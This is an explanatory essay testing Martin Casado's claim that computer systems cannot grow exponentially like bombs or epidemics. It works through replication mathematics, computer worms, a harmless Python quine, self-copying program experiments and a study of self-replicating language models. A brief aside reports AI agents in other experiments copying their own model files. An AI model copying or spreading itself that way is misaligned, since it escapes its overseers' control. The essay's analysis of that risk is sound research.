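# The claim that computer systems cannot show runaway exponential growth

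## What the claim says and what it is used to show

Some opponents of AI regulation argue that computer systems lack the self-multiplying process that makes nuclear weapons and epidemics so dangerous. In a fission bomb, splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. In an epidemic, sick people infect more people. This growth is exponential, meaning that the more there is, the faster it increases. These opponents say that computers have never shown such growth and never will, so governments have no reason to guard an AI model the way they guard plutonium or smallpox.

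The clearest version of the claim comes from Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He made it in 2024 while opposing a California bill on AI safety.

### Casado's statement and the bill behind it

The bill was SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which would have set safety testing and risk mitigation requirements for the makers of large AI models. Fortune (2024) reported that both chambers of the legislature passed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and described Casado as a particularly forceful voice among the investors who opposed it. Casado has said himself that a venture capitalist obviously has a bias here. He summarised the bill that August, while legislators were still changing the text, in a podcast episode with Sriram Krishnan, *SB 1047 passes the CA house*. He said it covered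 models whose training run cost more than $100 million. Their developers would report to a state agency on their safety measures, and would face liability for a catastrophe if they had not followed best practice.

His firm, a16z, had taken a public position a year earlier in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), where its co-founder argued that fears of existential catastrophe were misplaced and that open markets should shape AI's future. Casado's own case relies less on markets and more on engineering. He compares computers with bombs, and has worked on both. He ran physics simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where he worked in the nuclear weapons programme, and then took a doctorate in computer systems at Stanford, specialising in networking.

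The comparison came about ninety minutes into The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations* (2024), a podcast episode of 28 June in which Nathan Labenz interviewed Casado. Casado had just brought up CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, as a powerful technology that scientists mostly policed themselves and that turned out well. Labenz answered with the gene drive, a version of CRISPR that copies itself from one chromosome into its partner, so that the altered gene can spread through an entire population over generations. He thought the whole dispute over AI depended on a difference similar to the one between an ordinary edit, which stays where someone put it, and a gene drive, which spreads.

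Casado agreed about the difference but denied that computers fall on the dangerous side of it. He said he would support controls if someone had identified a mechanism with "massive destructive power". In his view, nuclear weapons have one because a bomb past criticality produces exponential growth, and biology can have one because organisms replicate. He then made the claim: "That has not been the case with the computer systems." He saw no indication that it ever would be, and he asked for a demonstration that was not "a platonic thought experiment". In the same answer he dismissed recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems will improve AI systems, which will then make further improvements.

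Two months later, Casado gave a sharper version of the claim when Sriram Krishnan asked him about *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner draws a rising line through successive GPT models and asks why anyone would expect it to stop. Casado replied that bit rates, processor cycles and memory had all looked as if they would climb forever before they levelled off. He said the only thing he knew of that keeps growing exponentially is life, because it takes energy from the sun and replicates, which he called "not a property of computer systems".

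His June claim was about a mechanism that takes off once it passes a certain point, while his August claim was about whether growth lasts. The August claim supports his conclusion less than it seems to. Growth doesn't last in a nuclear bomb either, because the device blows itself apart and ends the chain reaction almost as soon as it begins. The danger depends on how much happens before the growth stops, so showing that a computer process eventually levels off is little evidence that it is safe.

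### The basic terms

A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of increase is proportional to its current size. It then doubles at a fixed interval, called the doubling time. For example, suppose a self-copying program starts as one copy and doubles in number every ten minutes, while a technician installs 100 copies of another program every ten minutes. After 100 minutes, there are 1,024 copies of the first program and 1,000 of the second. After 200 minutes, there are more than a million copies of the first and 2,000 of the second.

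People often say "exponential" when they only mean "fast", which causes confusion in this debate because plenty of exponential growth is slow. Savings at two per cent interest, for example, take about 35 years to double. Casado's examples of bombs and germs are better described as runaway growth, which meets three conditions. First, it is above the threshold that nuclear physicists call criticality, so each copy, infection or fission causes on average more than one new one. Below that threshold, the process dies out. Second, it is quicker than the people in charge can respond. Third, it has room for many doublings before saturation, the slowing that sets in as the unused fuel, food or victims run out. Growth that saturates makes an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when plotted over time. Casado often uses the term, and he is right that the early part of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential.

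A replicator is anything that brings about copies of itself that can bring about further copies. Bacteria are replicators, and so are chain letters, although people do the copying for them. A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by copying itself, usually without any action by the user. A host is a machine on which a copy runs or could run. The payload is the part of a worm that does something other than spread, such as encrypting the owner's files for ransom. A worm can spread very quickly without carrying a payload, so the speed of an outbreak and its harm must be measured separately.

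Positive feedback, the broadest of these terms, means a loop in which an effect strengthens its own cause, whether or not anything gets copied. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up the sound, the amplifier makes it louder, and the microphone picks up the louder sound, until the loudspeaker howls. Something similar can happen in networks. Casado himself recalled that the early internet's engineers worried about congestion collapse, in which computers all reacting to a fault at once might bring the network down.

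### The argument in steps

Casado was talking, not writing a proof, and he never set the argument out in order. Put together from the two interviews, it goes roughly like this:

1. Governments should put controls on a technology itself, as opposed to its uses, only when someone has shown that it contains a mechanism of massive destructive power or otherwise breaks with what came before.
2. Nuclear weapons contain such a mechanism, and some biological agents do, because fission and replication grow exponentially.
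3. Computer systems have never shown growth of that kind.
4. Nothing indicates that they ever will, and a thought experiment does not count as an indication.
5. AI models are computer systems, with the same limits as other computer systems.
6. Lawmakers should therefore regulate what people do with AI, building on the law that already governs software, and should leave the models alone.

The last step is less hostile to regulation than it may sound. Casado told Sriram Krishnan that he would consider rules on deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and personal data inside models, and that he would fund a lot of research into "marginal risk", the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with software and a network. With Labenz he defended the makers of general-purpose tools, arguing that early security programs such as Nmap and Metasploit helped intruders as well as defenders, and society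 chose to pursue the intruders. But when Labenz proposed that a company selling autonomous telephone agents should make sure the agents refuse plainly criminal requests, Casado called that fair.

Casado's demand for evidence is also reasonable, because a law like SB 1047 imposes costs immediately. He traces much of the worry about AI to *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He says he loves the book but complains that it describes an ideal AI and no actual system. Anyone who wants to restrict actual systems should have evidence about them. But the demand doesn't specify what evidence would be enough, and it would be odd to require a disaster. Physicists in Chicago ran a controlled nuclear chain reaction in 1942, more than two years before anyone exploded a nuclear bomb, so they had physical evidence without a disaster. A laboratory demonstration in which programs copy themselves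 should count in the same way.

The argument's first problem is at step 3, because computer worms are clear examples of replicators, and Casado had discussed them himself. Less than half an hour before making the claim, he told The Cognitive Revolution about the Morris worm, an early internet worm, and about hospital computers going down with consequences for patients. A little later he remarked that worms had not been possible before the internet.

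He brought up the worm in an argument about how to regulate AI. The internet, he said, arrived with demonstrated attacks and a new strategic problem, since the countries that relied on it most were the most exposed. After years of debate, people still decided to regulate the applications and leave the underlying computer science open. AI had no comparable attacks as of mid-2024, so he saw even less reason to treat it more strictly. This is quite a good argument for step 6, but the worm counts against step 3 as he worded it.

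Step 4 has a different weakness. Labenz had suggested that AI differs from other software because developers train models instead of engineering them, and often do not know what a model will be able to do. Casado answered that nobody had understood the large systems he worked on either, least of all the internet. That is a fair reply to the claim that AI is uniquely mysterious, but if engineers did not know how their biggest systems would behave, he has little basis for saying what such systems will never do. Later in the same interview he said that "we actually understand" the properties of computers. Perhaps he meant that engineers know the physical limits of their machines but cannot foresee the social effects. He did not say so, but that would make his statements consistent, and his forecast would then depend entirely on the physical limits.

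None of this refutes his policy conclusion, for which he gives other arguments. He argues that computing power is a poor guide to danger, because a small model trained on sensitive data for a million dollars could be more dangerous than a general one that cost a hundred million. He also argues that liability would discourage companies such as Meta from releasing the open models that start-ups and academics depend on. Someone could accept that worms grow exponentially and still think SB 1047 was a bad bill. Someone could also support a rule because of harms that don't involve exponential growth. For example, when Labenz tested an early version of GPT-4 before its release, he found that it could play a convincing spear-phisher, tricking a chosen victim into giving up personal details.

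### Who else makes the argument

Few people seem to have put the claim in writing. It comes up mostly in talks and interviews, where nobody has to define "exponential" or say which computer systems they mean.

The most similar written argument is in an undated essay from the Internet Governance Project, which replies to the physicist Max Tegmark's warnings about AI. The essay argues that the real threat would be something that could preserve itself against human wishes and reproduce, and that machines do neither. It cites John von Neumann's theoretical work on self-replicating automata to argue that physical autonomy is the hardest part, and says programs are no closer to building the materials they need to exist than they were in 1950. It concludes that public policy should focus its concern on "biotechnology labs, not on software developers or AI". This is Casado's contrast between biology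 and computing, except that the essay considers whether a program could make its own hardware. A worm doesn't need to, because it uses machines that people have already built and plugged in.

Other writers reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons without mentioning exponentials. Bryan Cantrill, co-founder of a computer company, called it absurd to equate computer programs with nuclear weapons. His reason is that building things takes teamwork and persistence as well as intelligence, which he illustrated in *Intelligence is not Enough* (2023) with a string of hardware bugs that nearly put his company out of business. The economist Amar Bhidé, in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*, likened AI to telephony and vaccines, which developed gradually. A study described in Neuroscience News starts from the physical, social and political constraints on AI and concludes that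 rules should be set sector by sector, a policy close to Casado's.

Specialists in arms control tend to look at materials. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found a hopeful similarity between bombs and large language models, which both need finite physical inputs. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) describes a difference that points the other way from Casado's. Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce and leave traces that inspectors can find, it argues, whereas AI is essentially software and so is harder to contain. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* also holds that access to AI is harder to restrict, and adds that AI is not in itself a weapon.

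Critics have not engaged much with the exponential claim either. The podcaster Liron Shapira replied to the Labenz interview in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, which runs well over two hours. He did ask whether a "super intelligent virus" that made the world lose a week of work would not count as something new. But he left out the last third of the interview, on the grounds that it assumed no large extinction risk, and that third contains the exchange about bombs and gene drives.

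### Four readings

Casado's few sentences can bear at least four meanings, and evidence that destroys one of them may leave another untouched.

1. The impossibility reading: computers cannot, even in principle, replicate and grow exponentially.
2. The historical reading: they never have.
3. The containment reading: they have, but the growth is always contained and never catastrophic.
4. The self-improvement reading: AI capability will not grow by feeding on itself.

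The remark that exponential growth is a property of life and not of computers suggests the impossibility reading, which is the strongest of the four and the easiest to refute. One working program on a closed laboratory network would refute it if the program's copies made further copies and their number grew in proportion to how many already existed. The program would not have to escape the network or harm anyone.

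The phrase "has not been the case" is literally the historical reading. Refuting it requires a measured outbreak in which the number of infected hosts doubled at a steady pace several times before saturation. Size alone is not evidence of exponential growth. A company that sends a faulty update from its own servers to ten million machines can cause enormous damage without any exponential growth, because the machines that receive the update do not pass it on.

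The containment reading best fits the rest of what Casado said, since he knew about worms and tied the comparison to massive destructive power. But it concedes the growth that the historical reading denies, so nobody can defend both at once. A single outbreak that defenders failed to stop and that did catastrophic harm would refute the containment reading. "Catastrophic" needs to be defined before anyone looks at the record. Casado didn't define it, although the comparison to nuclear weapons implies a very high threshold. If no outbreak meets that threshold, the useful evidence concerns why outbreaks stopped. Limits built into computers and networks would support his forecast. If an author happened to choose a mild payload, or a defender happened to find a flaw in the code, the absence of past catastrophes is much weaker evidence about the next worm.

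The self-improvement reading concerns positive feedback, which doesn't require a system to copy itself. People have mocked the idea of self-improving AI for years. Idle Words' talk *Superintelligence* makes fun of it as the last premise behind the fear of an AI "explosion". Casado said that good theoretical studies show it will never happen, but he named none. Outbreaks of worms can't settle the matter either way, because a worm can flood a network without becoming more intelligent, and a model might become more intelligent while only one copy of it runs. Rising test scores can't settle it either, because growing budgets alone could produce them. Refuting this reading would take measurements showing that better AI speeds up the building of still better AI, strongly enough to keep the growth going after researchers subtract the contribution of extra money, chips and staff.

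## The mathematics that chain reactions, epidemics and copying programs share

The equation for exponential growth has terms for the multiplication factor and the generation time but none for the material, although Casado treats such growth as something that happens in uranium and living things but not in computers. The multiplication factor, R, is the average number of new copies, infections or fissions that each existing one causes. Physicists call it k, which the Nuclear Museum defines as the average number of neutrons from a fission that will cause another reaction. The generation time, T, is the average time from when a copy is made to when it makes its own copies.

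Suppose a process starts with N₀ copies and each causes R more. The next generation has N₀ × R members and the one after that has N₀ × R². After n generations:

N(n) = N₀ × R^n

The number of copies grows from one generation to the next if R is above 1, and the process dies out if R is below 1. If R is 2, a single copy has 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation. If R is 0.9, a thousand copies have about 350 in the tenth generation.

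To measure growth by the clock, replace the number of generations, n, with the elapsed time divided by the generation time, t/T. The equation then becomes:

N(t) = N₀ × e^(rt), where r = ln R / T

Here e is about 2.718, ln is the natural logarithm, and r is the growth rate, which is the increase per unit of time as a share of the current quantity. The quantity has doubled when e^(rt) equals 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r.

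### A bomb

In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave five introductory lectures at Los Alamos, where scientists were gathering to build the first atomic bombs. Edward Condon wrote them up as the *Los Alamos Primer*. The *Primer* (Serber and Condon, 1943) begins with a mass of uranium-235 so large and pure that no neutrons are lost. Each fission uses up one neutron and releases two, so R is 2. The *Primer* estimates that about 80 generations would split every nucleus in a kilogram. Its printed number of nuclei is about twenty times too high, judging by its own figure for the weight of a nucleus, but a twentyfold error changes the number of generations by only four or five. The correct number of nuclei is close to 2^81, so the estimate of about 80 generations holds.

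Each generation takes about 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so 80 of them take 0.8 microseconds. Reed (2017), in *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer*, gives the same generation time and a total of about a microsecond. Reed calculates that the first 66 generations, roughly four-fifths of the reaction, release less energy than a ton of TNT. Someone watching only those generations would see no sign that about fifteen more doublings would bring the total to 20,000 tons, which is enough to destroy a city and is all the energy in the kilogram.

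Real bombs fall well short of this ideal, because the core heats up and expands until too many neutrons escape. Reed puts the efficiency of the Hiroshima bomb at about 2 per cent.

R for uranium also depends on the isotope, the size of the lump and what surrounds it. Ordinary uranium is mostly uranium-238, which only fast neutrons can split. In Serber and Condon's calculation, each fission releases 2.2 neutrons, three-quarters of them are fast enough, and a quarter of those cause a fission before they slow down. This gives an R of about 0.4, so ordinary uranium cannot explode this way. Even pure uranium-235 stays below the threshold in a small lump, because too many neutrons leak out through the surface. Reed says that a bare sphere of it reaches the threshold at 52 kilograms, its critical mass, and that a reflecting metal shell a few centimetres thick can cut this by half or more.

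The R of a copying program is the same sort of product. If each copy tries 1,000 network addresses before someone removes it, and one address in 500 leads to a machine that will accept and run the program, R is 2. If the owners of three-quarters of those machines repair the flaw that lets the program in, R drops to 0.5 and the program dies out, although its code has not changed.

### A reactor

Exponential growth can also be easy to control. Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, was a stack of graphite and uranium that first ran on 2 December 1942. Its operators controlled it with strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, reported that with all the cadmium removed, R was about 1.0006 and the intensity doubled roughly every minute.

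An R so close to 1 makes growth slow, but it does not fully explain a doubling time of a minute. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, appear at the moment of fission, while a small percentage, called delayed neutrons, appear seconds later as the fragments of the split atoms decay. The pile's R exceeded 1 by less than the delayed neutrons' share, so the prompt neutrons alone could not keep the reaction growing, and any increase had to wait for the delayed ones. If all the neutrons had appeared at once and each generation had taken, say, a thousandth of a second, the same R would have doubled the intensity about every second.

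Fermi said the delayed neutrons made it fairly easy to run the pile by hand. The operators pulled out the last strip, waited a few minutes for the intensity to reach the level they wanted, and pushed the strip most of the way back. After that they moved it a centimetre or two now and then, mainly to correct for changes in atmospheric pressure. When the strip was one centimetre from the critical position, the intensity took about four hours to change by a factor of e.

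In *The Curve is Exponential*, a popular account of the first run of Fermi's reactor, Fermi announces that the curve is exponential, and everyone watches for 28 minutes until he orders a rod back in. In Fermi's own report, an automatic safety device ended the run. Either way, the growth was exponential and stopped when the rods went in.

That safety depended on keeping R within a narrow band. If the operators had raised it above 1 by more than the delayed neutrons' share, the prompt neutrons could have sustained the growth alone, and the doubling time could have dropped to a fraction of a second. Some software has a similar delay. A program that spreads only when someone opens an attachment has to wait for people to read their email, which a worm that spreads without anyone's action does not have to do.

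### Bacteria and the limits of supply

Under good conditions, some bacteria divide in two every 20 minutes, so R is 2 and the generation time is 20 minutes. One cell becomes about a billion in ten hours. After a full day, or 72 doublings, the colony would weigh about 4,700 tonnes at a trillionth of a gram per cell.

That never happens, because the food runs out. The simplest way to include a finite supply is the logistic equation, which computer scientists have also fitted to outbreaks of worms:

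dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The left side is how fast the number of copies, N, is changing. K is the largest number that the supply can support. When N is a tiny fraction of K, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is almost exactly exponential. When half the supply is gone, each copy multiplies at half its original rate. As N approaches K, growth slows to a stop. The graph of N over time is the S-shaped curve that Casado likes to point to.

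However, the limit slows growth only late in the outbreak. Starting from one copy, a program that doubles every ten minutes and can infect a million machines will have reached fewer than 1 per cent of them after 130 minutes, and 90 per cent about 100 minutes later. A thousand times as many machines would add only ten doublings, which take another 100 minutes. The limit therefore determines how large the outbreak gets, but it gives defenders very little extra time.

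### Epidemics

Epidemiologists usually have to infer R from the growth rate, because they can count new cases but can't see who infected whom. *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) uses the 1918 influenza pandemic as an example. In the median of 45 American cities, cases at first grew at 0.20 per day, doubling every three and a half days. A study of Japanese households put the average interval between one infection and the next at 2.85 days. Rearranging the formula for r gives R = e^(rT), which is 1.77 for these values.

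That formula assumes that every infection takes exactly the average time to cause the next. Wallinga and Lipsitch proved that this assumption gives the highest R that fits a given growth rate. When the intervals vary, the early infections start their own chains sooner, which more than makes up for the late ones, so a smaller R can produce the same growth. Using the actual spread of intervals, they calculated an R of 1.73.

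An epidemic with a high R can still grow slowly if its generation time is long. Wallinga and Lipsitch also discuss a hepatitis C epidemic in which each case caused between 2.9 and 6.8 others, depending on the formula. Its generation time was about 20 years, so cases took about seven years to double. Ebola in Liberia in 2014 had an R of 1.83 according to *A review of epidemiological parameters from Ebola outbreaks*, only slightly above that of the 1918 influenza. But *Transmission dynamics and control of Ebola virus disease (EVD)* puts its growth rate at 0.053 per day, which gives a doubling time of 13 days, almost four times as long as influenza's.

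The table compares how these processes grow while supplies are plentiful. The pile's generation time is an average calculated from its R and its doubling time.

| Process | R | Generation time | Doubling time | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235, no neutrons lost | 2 | 10 nanoseconds | 10 nanoseconds | 0.1 microseconds |
| Chicago Pile-1 | 1.0006 | about 0.05 seconds | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
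| Fast-growing bacteria | 2 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Influenza, 1918 | 1.73 | 2.85 days | 3.5 days | 5 weeks |
| Ebola, Liberia, 2014 | 1.83 | 12 to 15 days | 13 days | 4 months |
| Hepatitis C | 2.9 to 6.8 | 20 years | 7 years | 72 years |

To end an epidemic, people only have to prevent enough infections to bring R below 1. That means preventing more than a share of 1 − 1/R, which is half when R is 2 and about 42 per cent for the 1918 influenza. The Ebola review lists one set of estimates that splits an overall R of 1.8 into 0.8 from the community, 0.4 from hospitals and 0.6 from funerals. The estimates are rough, but if they are right, preventing infection in hospitals and at funerals would have been enough to end the epidemic.

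Liberia's confirmed Ebola cases peaked at 364 in the first week of September 2014, according to *Evaluating Subcriticality during the Ebola Epidemic in West Africa*. By late July 2015 the country had counted 3,897 confirmed cases in a population of several million. The epidemic had slowed because R, the average number of people each case infects, had fallen below 1, even though there were still many people left to infect. The paper's title calls this condition "subcriticality", a term from reactor physics.

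### Why a first copy often fails

R is an average, and a single copy may produce far fewer new copies than that. A process that starts from one copy can therefore die out by chance, even when R is above the threshold.

Let q be the probability that all the descendants of one copy eventually die out. If the copy makes k new ones, then all k of their lines must die out too, which has probability q^k if the lines are independent. The number k varies from copy to copy. A common assumption is that it follows a Poisson distribution, which describes something that has many chances to happen and a small probability each time. Averaging q^k over that distribution gives:

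q = e^(R(q − 1))

When R is 1 or less, the only solution between 0 and 1 is q = 1, so extinction is certain. When R is greater than 1, there is a second, smaller solution, which is the probability of extinction. It is about 0.42 when R is 1.5 and 0.20 when R is 2.

One failed release of a copying program is therefore weak evidence that the program can't spread. A program with an R below 1 would certainly have failed, but a program with an R of 1.5 would have failed 42 per cent of the time. The failure should therefore multiply an observer's odds for an R below 1, as against an R of 1.5, by only 2.4. Ten independent failures would multiply them by about 6,000, although failures that all come from the same bug are not independent. Luck matters much less once the program has spread a little. With twenty active copies and an R of 1.5, the chance that they all die out is about one in 40 million.

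Failure is more common when a few copies do most of the spreading. If defenders are equally likely to catch a copy at every stage of its life, the number of new copies it makes follows a geometric distribution. The probability of failure, q, is then 1/R, which is 0.67 when R is 1.5 and 0.50 when R is 2.

The designers of the bomb faced the same problem. Serber and Condon compare a neutron to a gambler who has one coin and slightly favourable odds, and who may still go broke early on. They estimate that a neutron in a core with an R of 1.3 has about a 30 per cent chance of starting a chain reaction. The low chance helped the designers while the pieces of the bomb were coming together, when a stray neutron could set it off too early. In their example, Serber and Condon expect one stray neutron during assembly but only a 15 per cent chance of a premature explosion, partly because R is still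 close to 1 for much of that time. Once the pieces were in place, the designers wanted a chain reaction to start, so they planned to add a strong source of neutrons rather than rely on a single one.

### Four tests for runaway growth

The comparison with bombs and germs requires a replicator as well as the three conditions for runaway growth. That makes four tests:

1. Copies can make further copies.
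2. R is greater than 1.
3. The process grows faster than people can respond.
4. The supply leaves room for many doublings.

A bomb passes all four. Ordinary uranium fails the second, and Chicago Pile-1, run as Fermi ran it, fails the third.

The third test depends on the response as much as on the process. Acting a day late against the 1918 influenza would mean about 22 per cent more cases, whereas a program that doubles every ten minutes can double 144 times in that day, more than enough to use up every computer on Earth.

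Compound interest is exponential but fails the first test. The bank adds an agreed percentage to the balance, but a borrower has to earn and pay that interest, so the money doesn't make more money by itself. Savings at two per cent also fail the third test, because they grow slowly enough to leave decades to intervene.

Moore's law also fails the first test. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, which he later put at about two years. But transistors do not make more transistors. Engineers design each generation of chips and factories build it, so the growth would stop if they stopped. The trend easily passes the fourth test, since it has had room for more than twenty doublings since the early 1970s.

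A process that fails the first test can still be dangerous, since positive feedback can do damage without copying anything, but it is a poor guide to how replicators behave. Casado's examples of computing trends that levelled off are all like Moore's law, in that people produced each improvement. We can infer very little from them about a program that makes its own copies.

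## Whether programs can replicate in the sense that organisms do

On the impossibility reading, Casado claims that computers cannot replicate and grow exponentially, even in principle. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how a machine could build another machine like itself. Later researchers wrote programs that copy themselves, and some let such programs arise from random code.

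### A machine that carries its own description

Von Neumann had to avoid a paradox. A machine that works from a complete plan of itself seems to need a plan that includes a copy of the plan, which must include another copy, and so on without end.

He avoided it by having the machine use the plan in two different ways. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle set out his scheme in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a description tells it to build, a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it, and a controller, which operates the other two. It also carries a description of these three parts, but the description does not have to describe itself. The machine reproduces as follows:

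1. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the description.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the description and builds a second constructor, copier and controller.
3. The controller attaches the duplicate description to the new machine.

The new machine has everything the old one had, so it can do the same. Cells also use DNA in these two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

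According to the university lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann considered replication alone trivial because crystals also replicate. He wanted to know what a machine needs before its descendants can evolve. His design allows evolution because a change in a machine's description alters the next machine, and the copier passes the change on to all later ones. After von Neumann's death, Arthur Burks completed his book, *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Pesavento (1995) described a working computer version of the design in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*.

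### A program that prints itself

The logician Stephen Kleene had proved a theorem in 1938 that leads to the same conclusion for software. Kleene's recursion theorem states that for any task a computer can perform on the text of a program, such as counting its letters, there is a program that performs the task on its own text. If the task is to print the text, the program prints itself. The theorem covers every programming language that can express all possible computations, so every such language must allow programs that reproduce their own text.

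Here is one in Python, a widely used language:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a pattern for the whole program under the name `s`, with one gap marked `%r`. In the pattern, `\n` starts a new line and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with the pattern itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which is the same two lines, character for character. The stored text plays the same role as von Neumann's description, because the program uses it once as instructions and once as material to copy.

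This program is harmless because it only displays text on a screen, and somebody has to run that text to produce another copy. Most self-copying programs use a simpler method. They have the computer duplicate the file that contains them, as people do when they back up a document.

### Cohen's definition of a virus

In *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (1984), Fred Cohen recounts that he thought of what he called the first computer virus on 3 November 1983, as an experiment for a weekly seminar on computer security. His paper on the subject was almost certainly the first academic work to define the term with any formality, according to DShield's *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)*.

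The journal version of that paper, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a "possibly evolved copy of itself". An infected program can infect others in turn. In Cohen's simplest example, an infected program adds the virus to one more program each time it runs, and then does its normal job. If people ran every infected program once a day, the number of infected programs would grow exponentially, doubling daily until few uninfected ones were left and growth levelled off.

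Worms and viruses are both replicators, but Cohen did not count worms as viruses because a worm can spread without altering other programs. He also stressed that a virus need not do damage. One of his example viruses asks the user's permission and then compresses files to save disk space.

Cohen traced the spread of computer viruses to three features of ordinary computer systems: people share information, those who receive it can pass it on, and a computer can treat any information as a program. Removing any of these features would stop a virus but would also make computers much less useful. He concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy at the time. Replication is hard to exclude from computers because they are general-purpose machines.

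### Replicators in laboratory experiments

Researchers have been running populations of self-copying programs for decades, so this is more than the platonic thought experiment Casado might call it. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs compete for memory and processor time. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how he started a colony from a replicator he had written and let random mutations alter its descendants. Some became parasites that had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbour's instead, much as a biological virus uses the machinery of a cell.

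Ray wrote the first replicator, so Tierra leaves open whether replicators can arise without a designer. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a "primordial soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, such as moving along the string or copying a byte. In each round, the software paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran it as one program and separated the halves again, with no reward for copying.

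In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. One replicator was a short loop that copies a byte into the neighbouring program, moves along one place and repeats. The researchers also planted a single hand-written replicator in fresh soups and ran each for 128 rounds. Replicators took over in 22 per cent of these runs, compared with 0.3 per cent when nothing was planted. A lone replicator often fails because its partner's code may run first and destroy it. Many epidemics and chain reactions end early through similar bad luck.

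Once a replicator was established, it typically took over half the soup in about log n rounds, where n is the number of programs. This is consistent with exponential growth, since a replicator that doubles every round needs only one more round to fill a soup twice as large. Although the programs ran inside one computer and not on a network, their growth shows that the claim is false if it means that runaway exponential growth in computer systems is impossible in principle.

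However, the speed depended on which programs could meet. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues placed the programs on a grid and let them interact only with near neighbours, replicators spread outwards as a wave. The time they took to fill the grid grew with the length of its sides, so a grid with four times as many programs took about twice as long.

Replicators also appeared in a simulation of the Z80, a commercial processor, which suggests that they are not specific to one invented language. But in a language with a single instruction, where the shortest replicator the researchers managed to write was 60 bytes long, none arose even after billions of executions. Replicators planted there still often took over quickly.

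The 2024 paper credited interaction between programs with creating most of the replicators. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team at Google, have since revised that explanation. Working in *BFF*, they built a detector that recognises a single replicator, so they no longer had to wait for one to take over. About one in every 29 million completely random strings was a replicator. When they chose bytes so that half were instructions, the figure was one in 450,000. The soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs on average. Interaction is therefore not a particularly good way to find replicators, but replicators need it to spread, because a program that never meets another has nothing to overwrite.

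The most recent of these experiments uses language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In the manuscript *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) trained a small model to produce one text, which he calls its genome and which is also a program. His software runs this program, which builds a second model and trains it on the genome. The software then gives the second model a fixed prompt, the model writes out the genome, and the cycle repeats. This is von Neumann's scheme, with training as the construction step.

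Hintze followed one line of models for three generations and had each model write 20 genomes. The three models made 14, 15 and 14 exact copies, and every error in the other genomes was fatal. He later added comments, lines that the computer copies but does not execute, to the genome. An error in a comment did no harm, and all 20 genomes that the altered model wrote contained it, so the models can pass on mutations.

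These models were tiny by current standards, with at most about 1.2 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Hintze also tried the method on Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pretrained language models available, using text it generated to train a new model. After about two days on a rented H200, a data-centre processor, the new model could copy the genome well, but it had recovered only about a third of its parent's lead over random guessing on standard tests. Copying the model's file would have been quick and exact, and AI agents in other experiments copy themselves that way.

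Hintze's replicators needed a lot of help. An AI coding assistant wrote the genomes and ran the experiments, and his software handled the running, training and prompting. He compares this help to what a cell provides for a virus. Some critics of AI risk would say it shows why programs are not like organisms at all.

### Whether a replicator must build its own body

In a 2023 post on his blog, Economics from the Top Down, Blair Fix argues that computers lack the abilities organisms evolved over billions of years to find food, turn it into more of their own bodies and repair damage. People build, power and repair computers, and Fix reckons that if they stopped doing so for the machines running ChatGPT, its intelligence would last a few seconds at best. He concludes that without a body that can sustain and replicate itself, the existential risk from AI is "precisely zero".

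The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen drew the distinction more abstractly. A living cell makes the enzymes that build its parts, so what builds the cell comes from inside it. A computer doesn't make the processor that runs its programs. The biologist Johannes Jaeger has used this idea to argue that AI systems are not agents in the way organisms are, because they don't have to keep making themselves to exist.

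Programs and organisms do differ in how they replicate. A bacterium in a dish of sugar and salts makes a second bacterium, including all the machinery needed to make a third, whereas a program makes only another pattern on a disk that a factory produced. Even von Neumann's self-replicating machine needed a supply of ready-made parts.

But the distinction doesn't separate dangerous growth from harmless growth. A smallpox virus can make proteins only inside a cell that somebody's body has already built and fed. A fission chain reaction makes no uranium-235 and destroys the supply that people have mined, enriched and assembled. If a replicator had to build its own body, neither smallpox nor the atomic bomb would count as one, yet the claim about computers depends on comparing computers with dangers like these. Hintze adds that no known organism is fully self-sufficient. Humans, for example,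 need a mate to reproduce and must get essential amino acids from food.

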